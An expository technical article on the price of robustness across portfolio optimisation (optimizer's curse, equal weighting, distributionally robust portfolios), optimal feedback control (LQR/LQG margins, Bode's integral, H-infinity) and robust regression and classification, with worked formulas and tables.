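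Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, considered the major problem with Markowitz's method to be that it tends to maximise the effects of errors in its inputs. *Error Maximization*, a chapter on asset allocation, explains that optimisation consistently puts too much into assets whose returns the investor has overestimated, or whose risks and correlations the investor has underestimated. Adding more assets usually makes the problem worse.

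### The optimizer's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler described the same bias for decisions in general in 2006, and named it the *optimizer's curse*. Suppose that V₁, …, Vₖ are unbiased estimates of the true values μ₁, …, μₖ of several alternatives, and that the decision maker picks the alternative with the highest estimate. Call this alternative i, and let j be the one that is truly best. Since Vᵢ is the highest estimate, it is at least as large as Vⱼ, and so

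E[Vᵢ] ≥ E[Vⱼ] = μⱼ ≥ E[μᵢ].

On average, the estimate for the chosen alternative is therefore at least as high as its true value, even though every estimate was unbiased before the choice. The average difference is the expected disappointment.

For example, if three alternatives are all worth 0 and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three estimates averages 3/(2√π), or 0.85. A decision maker who picks the alternative with the highest estimate therefore expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. With 30 such alternatives, the expected disappointment is 2.04.

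The disappointment shrinks when the alternatives differ clearly in value, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the original figures because of an error in the simulation. Some of the corrected results follow. The gap is the difference in true value between one alternative and the next best.

| Gap | Chance of choosing the best | Expected disappointment | Figure first published |
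|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.00 |

Their remedy is Bayesian. If the true values of such alternatives vary around a mean m with variance τ², and the estimates have error variance σ², the decision maker should replace each estimate V with

m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) · (V − m).

This pulls every estimate towards m, more strongly when the estimates are noisier. If m and the variances are correct, each adjusted estimate equals the expected true value given the data, so the option with the highest adjusted estimate does not, on average, turn out worse than estimated.

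When all the estimates are equally noisy, the adjustment leaves their order unchanged, so the decision maker picks the same alternative and only expects less from it. Overestimated returns do more harm to an investor who chooses how much to buy, because they also lead to positions that are too large.

### Comparison with equal weighting

The simplest alternative to optimisation is to put 1/N of the money into each of N assets, which requires no estimates. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared this rule with 14 models of portfolio choice on seven datasets. Some of the models had features to reduce estimation error. None consistently beat equal weighting on the Sharpe ratio (average excess return divided by its standard deviation), the risk-free return that an investor would accept instead of the portfolio, or the amount of trading.

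According to the 2006 draft, the authors estimated the inputs each month from the previous 120 months, computed the portfolio and recorded its return in the following month. The monthly Sharpe ratios for three of the datasets show how much the standard mean-variance method lost.

| Dataset | Mean-variance, fitted to the whole period | Mean-variance, out of sample | Equal weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
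| US sectors | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
| International indices | 0.209 | −0.072 | 0.128 |
| US size and value portfolios, with four factors | 0.536 | −0.003 | 0.175 |

The optimizer's curse also applies to the ratios in the first column. They overstate what optimisation could have achieved, because the same returns were used to choose the weights and to evaluate them.

A robust portfolio also failed to beat equal weighting, according to the draft. Garlappi, Uppal and Tan Wang designed this max-min portfolio for investors who are unsure of the expected returns. It is a weighted average of the mean-variance and minimum-variance portfolios. DeMiguel and colleagues did not report its results separately because, they argued, its performance must lie between that of its two components. That isn't quite right, since a mixture of two portfolios can have a higher Sharpe ratio than either.

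Ignoring expected returns worked better. In the draft, the portfolio that minimized estimated variance without short selling had a higher Sharpe ratio than equal weighting in four of the six datasets reported, but the difference was statistically significant in only one.

A short calculation explains why optimisation needs so much data. Suppose that the investor knows Σ and estimates μ from M independent months, so that the error e in the estimate has covariance Σ/M. This error moves the portfolio by δ = (1/γ)Σ⁻¹e. Since the objective is quadratic, the move costs exactly (γ/2)δᵀΣδ = eᵀΣ⁻¹e/(2γ), which averages N/(2γM). Let S be the Sharpe ratio of the best possible portfolio and Sₑ that of equal weighting. With perfect information the investor would achieve an objective value of S²/(2γ), and with equal weighting, if the total amount invested is right, Sₑ²/(2γ). Optimisation therefore does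 better on average only if

S² − Sₑ² > N/M,

which is one of the conditions that DeMiguel and colleagues derive. With 25 assets and 120 months, N/M is 0.208. If equal weighting has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.18, the best portfolio would need one above 0.49.

The investor must also estimate Σ, which makes the requirement stricter. For values typical of the US stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues calculate that optimisation would need around 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal weighting with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

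The same calculation gives the size of the optimizer's curse for a portfolio. When Σ is known, the investor's estimate of the objective averages (S² + N/M)/(2γ), while its true value averages (S² − N/M)/(2γ). The difference is N/(γM), twice the loss from choosing the wrong portfolio.

### Objections to the comparison

Mark Kritzman argued in 2006 that "error maximization" was hype, using examples with eight country indices that had nearly identical returns and four very different indices. The two-asset example partly supports him. If the investor cannot sell short, the mistaken 9% estimate leads them to put everything in the first asset. The weights are far from 50% each, but the expected return is still 8% and the standard deviation rises only from 19.95% to 20%. Errors among close substitutes do serious harm only when the investor can take large offsetting positions.

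However, in the 2006 draft, the mean-variance portfolio with a ban on short selling still had a lower Sharpe ratio than equal weighting in four of the six datasets reported. In a reply to Kritzman, Michaud tested Kritzman's two examples and found that the optimised portfolios did worse on average than equal weighting on new data.

Other objections concern the inputs. In 2010 Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington blamed the poor results on estimating expected returns from short rolling windows, and Benefits Canada, a trade magazine, complained that equal weighting makes no use of essential investment knowledge. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the comparison with different window lengths and holding periods, and neither change produced portfolios that systematically beat equal weighting. This does not answer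 the objection about investment knowledge, because an investor whose forecasts are better than a historical average has a smaller error e and may well gain from optimisation. DeMiguel and colleagues recommend equal weighting only as a benchmark.

The method of testing may also have exaggerated the failure. In one dataset, the mean-variance weights ranged from −3,797,409% to 969,094%. Weights this extreme can arise because the authors divided the weights by their sum, which may be close to zero. However, they reported similar conclusions for portfolios that include the risk-free asset, which don't need this division.

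The choice of dataset can also favour optimisation. Li examined 13 rules that other researchers had claimed were better than equal weighting. All 13 beat it on a popular set of 25 US portfolios grouped by company size and book-to-market ratio, but the result was the opposite across 6,000 sampled datasets.

### Too much protection in a 150-asset portfolio

In these comparisons, the investor did not know the expected returns. Bertsimas and Sim's 2004 paper on the uncertainty budget Γ includes a simulation in which the investor does know them, and only the outcomes are uncertain. It has 150 assets with independent returns. Expected returns rise evenly from 1.1503 for the safest asset to 1.200 for the riskiest, where 1.200 means a gain of 20%. Each asset's return is either above or below its expected value, with equal probability, by a fixed amount that rises from 0.024 for the safest asset to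 0.290 for the riskiest. The robust portfolio maximises the expected return minus the sum of the Γ largest possible shortfalls from individual assets, without short selling.

| Γ | Mean return | Standard deviation | Portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.200 | 0.289 | only the riskiest asset |
| 5 | 1.184 | 0.025 | about 90 assets with the highest expected returns |
| 40 | 1.168 | 0.013 | all 150 assets, with less in the riskier ones |
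| 45 | 1.150 | 0.024 | only the safest asset |

The first step, from Γ = 0 to Γ = 5, lowers the mean return by only 1.6 percentage points but cuts the standard deviation by 91%. The nominal problem (Γ = 0) is easy to improve on, though, because it ignores risk and its solution puts all the money into a single asset.

The last step makes both figures worse. At Γ = 40, the portfolio divides its risk equally, so that each asset can lose at most 0.001025 of the investor's wealth relative to its expected return. Forty such losses reduce the portfolio's return from the expected 1.1678 to a worst case of 1.1268. Holding only the safest asset gives almost the same worst case, 1.1267, and raising Γ does not change it because only one asset can fall short. At Γ = 45 the diversified portfolio's worst case falls to 1.1217, so the robust solution switches entirely to the single asset.

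The single asset reaches its worst case half of the time, while the diversified portfolio returns less than 1.1217 with probability at most 0.12%, by the bound exp(−Γ²/2n). Guarding against such an unlikely combination of losses removes the benefit of diversification. Γ = 45 gives the best worst case for its uncertainty set, but an investor who cares about average return and spread should prefer Γ = 40.

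### Distributionally robust optimisation

An investor with only a sample of past returns may be unsure of the whole probability distribution, including the correlations that determine how much diversification helps. In *distributionally robust optimisation*, the uncertainty set consists of probability distributions, and the decision minimises the expected loss under the worst of them. A common choice of set is a *Wasserstein ball*, which contains every distribution within a Wasserstein distance ε of the empirical distribution. The empirical distribution gives each of the n past observations a probability of 1/n. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other.

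This looks like a very hard problem, since the inner maximum ranges over infinitely many distributions. Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani and Daniel Kuhn showed in 2018 that for many losses it reduces to an ordinary optimisation problem. Let L(x) be the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the data, for a fixed decision x. Moving an observation by a distance d raises its loss by at most L(x)d, so moving probability by an average distance of ε raises the expected loss by at most εL(x). If the loss is convex in the data and the data can take any value, this limit is exact, because a convex function comes arbitrarily close to its steepest slope far enough out, and one can move a tiny share of the probability that far. The worst-case expected loss is then

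average loss on the sample + ε L(x).

If the data have a limited range, the formula is still an upper bound but may be too pessimistic.

For an investor who only wants a high return, the loss is minus the portfolio's return. With Euclidean distance, L(x) is the length of the vector x, so the robust investor maximises the average past return minus ε√(Σxⱼ²). If the weights must add up to 1, this length is smallest when they are all equal. The robust portfolio therefore approaches equal weighting as the radius ε grows, and equal weighting is the best choice for an investor who hardly trusts the data.

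Variance requires a different distance, since a tiny probability moved very far can raise the variance without limit. Blanchet, Chen and Zhou (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection with Wasserstein Distances*, therefore limit the average squared distance to δ. They prove that the robust problem has the same solutions as

minimise (sample standard deviation of the portfolio) + √δ‖x‖
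subject to Σxⱼ = 1 and (sample mean return) ≥ α + √δ‖x‖,

where α is the lowest acceptable expected return. The norm ‖x‖ depends on how one measures distance between returns, and is the Euclidean length if that distance is Euclidean. The penalty appears in both lines because moving the observations by a root-mean-square distance of √δ can raise the portfolio's standard deviation, or lower its mean, by at most √δ‖x‖. The result does not require normally distributed returns. Fund managers already add similar penalties to obtain portfolios with fewer stocks, much as statisticians penalise large coefficients in regression.

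The investor still has to choose the radius. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give a rule that makes the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with a stated probability, such as 95%. With that probability, the true expected loss of the chosen portfolio is no greater than the computed worst-case loss, which strongly protects the investor against the optimizer's curse. But with n observations of N assets, this radius shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/N) when N is more than two. Halving it for ten assets would take 1,024 times as much data, so in practice Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn choose the radius by testing several values on held-back data.

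Blanchet and colleagues require only that the ball contain some distribution, not necessarily the true one, for which the truly optimal portfolio would be optimal. They choose the smallest ball that does so with the desired confidence, and √δ then shrinks like 1/√n for any fixed number of assets. The theory relies on having many more observations than assets, but their own test, on stocks from the S&P 500 between 2000 and 2017, used 100 stocks and only 108 observations. They nevertheless report average returns at least as good as those of the rival models, with much less variability. This is encouraging, but it covers only one market over one period.

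### When a robust portfolio costs nothing

A robust solution can outperform the nominal solution on the true data, where the nominal solution is no longer optimal, though never on the nominal data. Bertsimas and colleagues found such a reversal with ten assets and 300 months of returns. They compared robust portfolios with portfolios that exactly minimised the probability of losing money for a given expected return. On the original data, this probability was up to 2 or 3 percentage points lower for the exact portfolios than for the better robust ones. After random changes of up to 2% in every recorded return (counting the original stake as part of the return), at least one of the robust methods beat the exact portfolio at every level of expected return.

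The mean-variance problem shows how large the estimation error must be for this to happen. Suppose again that Σ is known, and let the uncertainty set for μ be the ellipsoid around its estimate that lowers the expected return of a portfolio x by at most κ√(xᵀΣx). The robust portfolio has the same proportions as the nominal one but is smaller, by a factor of 1 − κ/Ŝ, where Ŝ is the estimated Sharpe ratio of the best portfolio. (If κ exceeds Ŝ, the investor buys nothing.) To keep the calculation simple, let the investor fix the factor c in advance. The true value of the objective then averages

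(1/2γ) · [2cS² − c²(S² + N/M)].

This is largest at c* = S²/(S² + N/M), which is below 1 whenever there is estimation error. Any c between 2c* − 1 and 1 gives a better average result than the nominal portfolio, for which c = 1.

With ten assets, a true monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.2 and 120 months of data, c* is 0.32, so 2c* − 1 is negative and every reduction improves the average result. Even holding no risky assets would be better on average than the nominal portfolio. With 1,200 months, c* rises to 0.83, and the investor can reduce the portfolio by up to 34% without doing worse on average than the nominal portfolio. With perfect estimates, c* is 1 and any reduction makes the average result worse.

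## Optimal feedback controllers and their stability margins

Errors in an investor's estimates lead to a poor portfolio, but the portfolio doesn't change next month's returns. A feedback controller, by contrast, responds to measurements that its earlier commands have influenced. An autopilot measures an aircraft's pitch, moves the control surfaces and measures again. If the surfaces are more effective than the autopilot's designers assumed, each correction overshoots, and the corrections may grow until the aircraft is out of control. The *stability margin* is the largest error a controlled system can tolerate without becoming unstable. An optimal controller may have a large margin or almost none, depending on what it can measure.

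### The regulator with full measurements

In this section, x is the *state*, the numbers that describe the system at a given moment, such as position and speed, and u is the controller's command. The best-known optimal controllers are designed for a linear model and a quadratic cost function, which penalises deviations of the state from zero and the effort of correcting them. If the controller can measure the whole state exactly, the optimal controller is the *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR).

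John Doyle's 1978 example has two state variables, and a prime denotes a rate of change:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w
x₂′ = x₂ + u + w

Here w is random noise. Without control, any deviation grows exponentially. The cost is the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a larger q puts more weight on small deviations and less on saving effort. The regulator is

u = −f(x₁ + x₂), where f = 2 + √(4 + q).

Now suppose that the command has m times the effect that the model predicts. Apart from the noise, the state is then a combination of terms that vary with time t as eˢᵗ, where s is a root of

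s² + (mf − 2)s + 1 = 0.

The system is stable if every root has a negative real part, which for this quadratic means m > 2/f. Since f is always greater than 4, the system remains stable as long as the command has at least half its expected effect.

Every regulator with a single command has at least this margin. To see why, cut the loop where the command enters the system and send in a sine wave of frequency ω. Let −L(jω) be the complex number that describes how the size and timing of the returning signal differ from those of the original. When L = −1, the signal returns unchanged and the oscillation sustains itself. The regulator satisfies |1 + L(jω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency, an inequality due to Rudolf Kalman. In Doyle's example,

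|1 + L(jω)|² = 1 + qω²/(1 + ω²)².

L therefore always stays at least 1 away from the critical point −1. If the gain is wrong by a factor m, the loop becomes mL, and stability can be lost only if L reaches −1/m. For every m above ½, −1/m lies between −2 and 0, an interval which L cannot enter, so the loop stays stable. The course notes *Guaranteed gain and phase margins for LQR* apply the same geometry to timing errors. When L has magnitude 1, its angle must differ from that of −1 by at least 60°, so the loop tolerates any phase shift of less than 60°.

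P. K. Wong proved in 1975 that the gain margins also hold when several commands are wrong at once, according to *Editorial*, a short history of stability margins (Safonov and Fan, 1997). In *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators*, Safonov and Athans (1977) extended the result to phase shifts and some nonlinear errors.

For this guarantee, Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980), in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs*, require full measurement of the state, commands that can stabilise the system, and a cost function that reflects every unstable motion. If there are several commands, the cost function must also contain no products of different commands. They give an example with such products in which the margins are arbitrarily small. The guarantee covers only errors where the command enters the system. Postlethwaite (2000) adds, in an email to a colleague,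 that controllers which sample their measurements only approach these margins as the sampling rate increases.

### Doyle's counterexample

Few controllers can measure the whole state. The *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) controller estimates it from noisy measurements with a Kalman filter, which runs a copy of the model and corrects the estimate whenever the model's predictions differ from the measurements. If the noise is Gaussian, feeding these estimates to the regulator gives the lowest possible expected cost.

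By 1975, however, engineers had had some disappointing results with LQG designs. Safonov and Fan describe a simulation in which an LQG controller caused a Trident submarine to surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that LQG controllers have no guaranteed stability margins in general.

In Doyle's example, the controller measures only y = x₁ + v, where v is noise of intensity 1. The noise w has intensity σ. The filter corrects each of its two estimates by d times the error in its prediction of y, where

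d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

The system now has four state variables, the original two and their estimates. The blog post *no gain margins lqg* (2017) works out the full polynomial whose roots determine stability:

s⁴ + (d + f − 4)s³ + (6 − 2d − 2f + df)s² + (d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df)s + 1 + (1 − m)df.

For stability, all the coefficients must be positive. The last two depend on m, and give

1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df).

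Both limits approach 1 as d and f grow. The upper limit is exact, but the full Routh–Hurwitz test, which checks the signs of the roots, gives a slightly stricter lower limit. The table compares the exact limits with those of the regulator that measures both states.

| q and σ | f and d | LQR: largest drop in gain | LQG: largest drop | LQG: largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 4 | 50% | 7.6% | 6.25% |
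| 1 | 4.24 | 53% | 7.9% | 5.6% |
| 100 | 12.2 | 84% | 6.2% | 0.67% |
| 10,000 | 102 | 98% | 0.95% | 0.0096% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,002 | 99.8% | 0.10% | 0.0001% |

The regulator tolerates any rise in gain, and it tolerates larger drops as q increases. The LQG controller's tolerance for a rise shrinks almost to zero. Even at its largest, it is far below the usual flight control requirement that the system remain stable if the gain doubles or halves.

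The difference arises because the filter's model uses m = 1. When the true gain changes, the filter incorrectly predicts the effect of every command and passes the error on to the regulator. Lehtomaki and colleagues show that the regulator's margins would return if the filter had the correct model of the altered system, but this would require knowing the modelling error in advance.

Doyle pointed out that engineers had often increased q and σ as an informal way of making a design less sensitive. In this example, doing so eventually destroys the margin. The result shows that optimality doesn't guarantee a stability margin, so designers must check the margins of each design, but it doesn't show that every LQG controller is fragile. The problem isn't limited to systems that are unstable without control, since Doyle says that stable examples are easy to construct.

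### The price of a larger margin

Doyle suggested giving up some of the filter's accuracy by designing it for fictitious noise as well as the real noise. If the fictitious noise enters at the same place as the command, the filter relies less on its model of the command's effect and more on the measurements.

In the same example, we can calculate how much robustness increases the expected cost. With regulator gain f, the expected cost is 5fσ plus f² times the variance of the error in the estimate of x₁ + x₂. The table shows the results for q = σ = 1 when the filter's design includes fictitious noise in the equation for x₂.

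| Intensity of fictitious noise | Expected cost | Price of robustness | Gain errors tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 401 | 0 | −7.9% to +5.6% |
| 10 | 518 | 29% | −13.9% to +15.3% |
| 100 | 1,015 | 153% | −22.6% to +34.9% |

If the true gain is 10% higher than expected, the optimal controller is unstable and its cost is unlimited, while the other two remain stable. A designer who does not know the gain to within 10% would therefore probably accept the 29% increase in cost. Reaching a tolerance of 35% increases the cost much more.

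### Bode's sensitivity integral

Feedback reduces the effect of disturbances at some frequencies but usually amplifies them at others. The *sensitivity function* S = 1/(1 + L) gives the factor by which it multiplies a disturbance at each frequency. Hendrik Bode showed that for stable systems the total of ln|S| over all frequencies is fixed, and later work extended this to unstable ones:

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π × (sum of the real parts of the unstable poles).

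The unstable poles are the growth rates of the motions that would grow if the loop were cut. If there are none, the integral is zero, so any reduction in ln|S| at some frequencies is exactly offset by an increase at others. If there are any, the increases must exceed the reductions. In *Respect the Unstable*, the printed version of a 1989 lecture, Stein (2003) treats this as a conservation law and compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move the dirt but never get rid of it.

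The smallest distance between L and −1 is 1/Mₛ, where Mₛ is the largest value of |S|. An Mₛ of 2 guarantees stability if the gain doubles or falls by a third, or if the phase shifts by up to 29°. In Doyle's example, |S| at zero frequency is 1 + df, so with q = σ = 1 the LQG controller multiplies a constant disturbance by about 19.

Bode's law holds only if L falls at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies. The regulator's L falls only as 1/ω, so |S| can stay at or below 1 at every frequency, even for an unstable system, and it does because |1 + L| is never below 1. According to Lehtomaki and colleagues, L always falls at the faster rate in physical systems. The regulator's guarantee therefore holds for an idealised loop, without the additional lags of real sensors and motors. In Doyle's example with full measurements, increasing q from near zero to a million raises the phase margin from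 60° to almost 90° but cuts the delay that the loop can tolerate from 0.28 to 0.0016 units of time, because the controller reacts much faster.

In theory, a designer could spread the unavoidable increase in ln|S| thinly over a very wide range of frequencies. Stein objected that hardware follows its model only up to some frequency Ωₐ, the *available bandwidth*. Suppose that |S| rises in proportion to frequency up to Ω₁, stays at its peak Mₛ until Ωₐ, and equals 1 beyond that. With one unstable pole p, Bode's integral becomes

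Ω₁(ln Mₛ − 1) + (Ωₐ − Ω₁) ln Mₛ = πp,

and so

Mₛ = exp((πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ).

Stein applied this to the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its pitch was so unstable that flying it by hand would have been like balancing a one-foot stick. With p = 6, Ω₁ = 3 and Ωₐ = 40 radians per second, the peak is about 1.7. A practical version of this design had a phase margin of 35°, but the military specification required 45°. Several teams failed to find an acceptable controller, and the aircraft flew only because the authorities relaxed the requirement.

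Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, checked the argument against detailed models of the X-29. In one of them, numerical integration of ln|S| gave 9.5872, exactly π times the unstable pole of 3.0517. Stein had attributed the available bandwidth of 40 radians per second to the bending of the airframe and the computer's sampling rate. Grauer found that the bandwidth depended mainly on the actuators and the control law together, and that changing the control law could raise it from about 16 to 40 radians per second. So although Bode's integral is a strict limit, a different control law can change Stein's value for the smallest possible peak. Grauer considers the calculation useful for insight but too imprecise to set limits for a design.

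### H-infinity design

LQG design minimises an average over random noise, so a high peak in amplification over a narrow range of frequencies may add little to that average. *H-infinity* design, which George Zames introduced to control theory in 1981, instead minimises the largest amplification at any frequency. This is equivalent to minimising the effect of the worst disturbance of a given total energy, so it is a min-max problem like the robust counterpart.

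The method can also guarantee stability when the model is wrong. It represents the model error as an extra component that receives a signal from the controlled system and returns another. If the error amplifies signals by at most a, and the rest of the loop amplifies them by less than 1/a at every frequency, any signal shrinks each time it goes around the loop. The system then remains stable for every such error, so a designer can turn a limit on the model error into a limit on the peak amplification of the rest of the loop.

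A system with one state variable shows how designing for the worst disturbance affects nominal performance. Let x′ = −x + u + w, with cost x² + u² and the controller u = −kx. For random noise of intensity 1, the average cost is (1 + k²)/(2(1 + k)). For the worst disturbance, the ratio of total cost to the disturbance's energy is (1 + k²)/(1 + k)². The regulator has k = 0.414, which gives an average cost of 0.414 and a worst-case ratio of 0.586. The H-infinity controller has k = 1, which gives 0.5 for both. Compared with the regulator, it lowers the worst-case ratio by 15% and raises the average cost by 21%.

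Protecting against the worst case can raise the average cost much more if the system is unstable. With x′ = x + u + w, the regulator has k = 2.414, an average cost of 2.41 and a worst-case ratio of 3.41. Raising k to 4 cuts the worst-case ratio by 45%, to 1.89, and raises the average cost by only 17%. But bringing the ratio close to its lower limit of 1 requires increasing k without bound, which also increases the average cost without bound. Designers therefore have good reason to stop short of the H-infinity optimum.

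*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) derives upper and lower bounds on this loss for controllers that face both random noise and a limited adversarial disturbance. The best such controller is an H-infinity controller, though not the H-infinity-optimal one. The bounds are small when disturbances can push the state about equally easily in every direction, and large when disturbances have an especially strong effect in one direction. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (2023) extends the approach to controllers that must estimate the state. Older methods that combine the average and worst-case objectives, known as mixed H₂/H-infinity design, often produce controllers that are complicated to compute, and they do not show how the loss depends on the system's properties.

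## Regression and classification models simple enough to solve exactly

For controllers with one state variable, a short formula gave both the average cost and the worst case. Linear regression and a few simple classifiers allow similar calculations for learned models. These calculations show what causes a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and when there is none.

### Least squares with errors in the data

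Linear regression predicts a target as a weighted sum wᵀx of an input's features. Each row of the matrix X holds one training input, and the vector y holds the targets. Ordinary least squares chooses the weights w that minimise ‖y − Xw‖, the length of the vector of prediction errors (residuals).

Suppose that the recorded inputs contain errors, so that the true matrix is X + Δ. All we know about Δ is that its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is at most ρ. El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, minimised the worst-case residual for errors of this kind. For fixed weights, the worst case has a simple form:

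max over Δ of ‖y − (X + Δ)w‖ = ‖y − Xw‖ + ρ‖w‖.

To prove this, write r for the residual vector y − Xw. By the triangle inequality, ‖r − Δw‖ ≤ ‖r‖ + ‖Δw‖ ≤ ‖r‖ + ρ‖w‖. The error matrix Δ = −ρ r wᵀ/(‖r‖‖w‖) reaches this bound, because it has norm ρ and lengthens r by ρ‖w‖ without changing its direction. If the targets contain errors too, the same argument holds with √(‖w‖² + 1) in place of ‖w‖.

The robust counterpart is therefore ordinary least squares with a penalty on large weights. Setting its gradient to zero gives

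(XᵀX + μI)w = Xᵀy, where μ = ρ‖r‖/‖w‖.

This is the equation of ridge regression, or Tikhonov regularisation, which statisticians had long used to keep weights small. El Ghaoui and Lebret point out that the robust version gives a rigorous way to choose the size of the penalty, since ρ describes how accurate the data are.

The penalty also makes predictions less sensitive to changes in the input. Changing an input by δ changes the prediction by wᵀδ, which is at most ‖w‖‖δ‖, so ‖w‖ is the model's Lipschitz constant. For example, weights of 6 and −4 exactly fit two training examples with features (10, 10) and (0.1, −0.1) and targets 20 and 1. With ρ = 0.5, the robust weights are smaller, at 1.29 and 0.70.

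| | Exact fit | Robust fit, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Residual on the recorded data | 0 | 0.94 |
| Lipschitz constant | 7.21 | 1.47 |
| Worst-case residual | 3.61 | 1.68 |

The robust model fits the second example badly, but its predictions are about a fifth as sensitive to the input. For any ρ up to 0.144, however, the exact fit is also the robust optimum in this example, so robustness requires no loss of fit. The length ‖r‖ has a kink at zero, so moving away from an exact fit immediately increases the residual at a steady rate, and for small ρ the reduction in the penalty is too small to offset that increase.

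### Penalties for other kinds of error

The form of the penalty depends on the uncertainty set. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, let the errors in each feature vary separately, so that the error in column j of X has a length of at most cⱼ. The worst case then points every column's error along the residual, and the worst-case residual is

‖y − Xw‖ + Σ cⱼ|wⱼ|.

When all the cⱼ are equal, this is equivalent to the Lasso, a popular method that sets many weights to exactly zero, and robustness explains why it does so. Giving feature j a small weight reduces the residual's length at a rate of |xⱼᵀr|/‖r‖, where xⱼ is the feature's column of data, and raises the penalty at a rate of cⱼ. The first rate is also the length of the smallest error that would make the column uncorrelated with the residual. The Lasso therefore uses a feature only if no permitted error could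 do this.

This protection doesn't make the weights stable. Xu and colleagues also prove that a method that favours zero weights in this way cannot be algorithmically stable, meaning that a small change in the training set can substantially change the fitted model. For example, if two features are identical, the Lasso may put all the weight on either one, and a tiny change in the data can decide which.

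Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, extended the identity to any penalty ρh(w) in which h is a norm. The matching uncertainty set contains every Δ for which ‖Δv‖ is at most ρh(v) for all vectors v. They also showed that many natural uncertainty sets have no exact penalty. If each entry of X may be wrong by up to λ, the worst-case residual is

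√(Σ (|rᵢ| + λ Σ|wⱼ|)²),

where the outer sum is over the training examples. This lies between ‖r‖ + λΣ|wⱼ| and ‖r‖ + √n·λΣ|wⱼ|, and with many examples n the two limits are far apart. When the equivalence fails, the robust problem and the penalised problem may have no solution in common, however one sets the size of the penalty.

### Trade-offs that remain with unlimited data

So far the errors were in the training data. An adversary may instead change each new input by up to ε after training. In 2020 Adel Javanmard, Mahdi Soltanolkotabi and Hamed Hassani calculated the exact trade-off for linear regression with normally distributed features. A perturbation of length ε can increase the size of any residual by ε‖w‖, so the worst-case squared error averages

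E(|r| + ε‖w‖)² = s² + 2√(2/π)·εs‖w‖ + ε²‖w‖²,

where s² is the ordinary mean squared error.

Suppose the features are independent with variance 1, the true weights have length 1, and the target contains noise with variance 0.25. The true weights have the lowest ordinary error, 0.25, and a worst-case error of 0.90 when ε = 0.5. Shrinking them by 27% gives the lowest worst-case error, 0.79, but raises the ordinary error to 0.32. More training data would not help, because the calculation already assumes the true weights are known. Without the noise, the true weights would also have the lowest worst-case error for any ε up to √(2/π), about 0.80, again because of the kink at an exact fit.

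The conflict can be much more severe in classification. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a problem with two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. One feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are independent and normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. The adversary may change each feature by up to ε.

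For example, let p = 0.95, d = 40,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature predicts the label correctly only 51.2% of the time, but the average of all 40,000 is almost never wrong. The adversary can shift that average by ε. The table compares three classifiers, each of which predicts the sign of the quantity in the first column.

| Quantity | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.03 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.06 |
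|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| average of the weak features | over 99.99% | 50% | close to 0 |
| that average + 0.015x₁ | 99.99% | 94.8% | 0.07% |

Tsipras and colleagues prove that if ε is at least 2η, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δp/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

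The proof uses inputs on which x₁ indicates one class and the weak features follow the other class's distribution. These conflicts make up 5% of clean inputs, and in them the weak features are right. A classifier with 99% accuracy can therefore follow x₁ in at most a fifth of them. The adversary shifts every weak feature by 2η towards the wrong class, which gives the weak features exactly that class's distribution. Conflicts then make up 95% of inputs, and x₁ is right. The classifier cannot distinguish these conflicts from clean ones, so it still follows x₁ in at most a fifth of them, which is 19% of all attacked inputs. In the remaining 5% of attacked inputs, all the features indicate the wrong class. A classifier could get these right only by making mistakes on the far more common clean inputs where all the features agree, so these inputs cannot raise the 19% limit.

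The bound depends on the assumption ε ≥ 2η. If ε is smaller, the adversary cannot fully imitate the other class. At ε = 0.03, for example, the third classifier in the table has almost perfect clean accuracy and nearly the same robust accuracy as x₁ alone. The bound also requires x₁ to be unreliable, since with p = 1 that feature alone would be perfectly accurate and robust.

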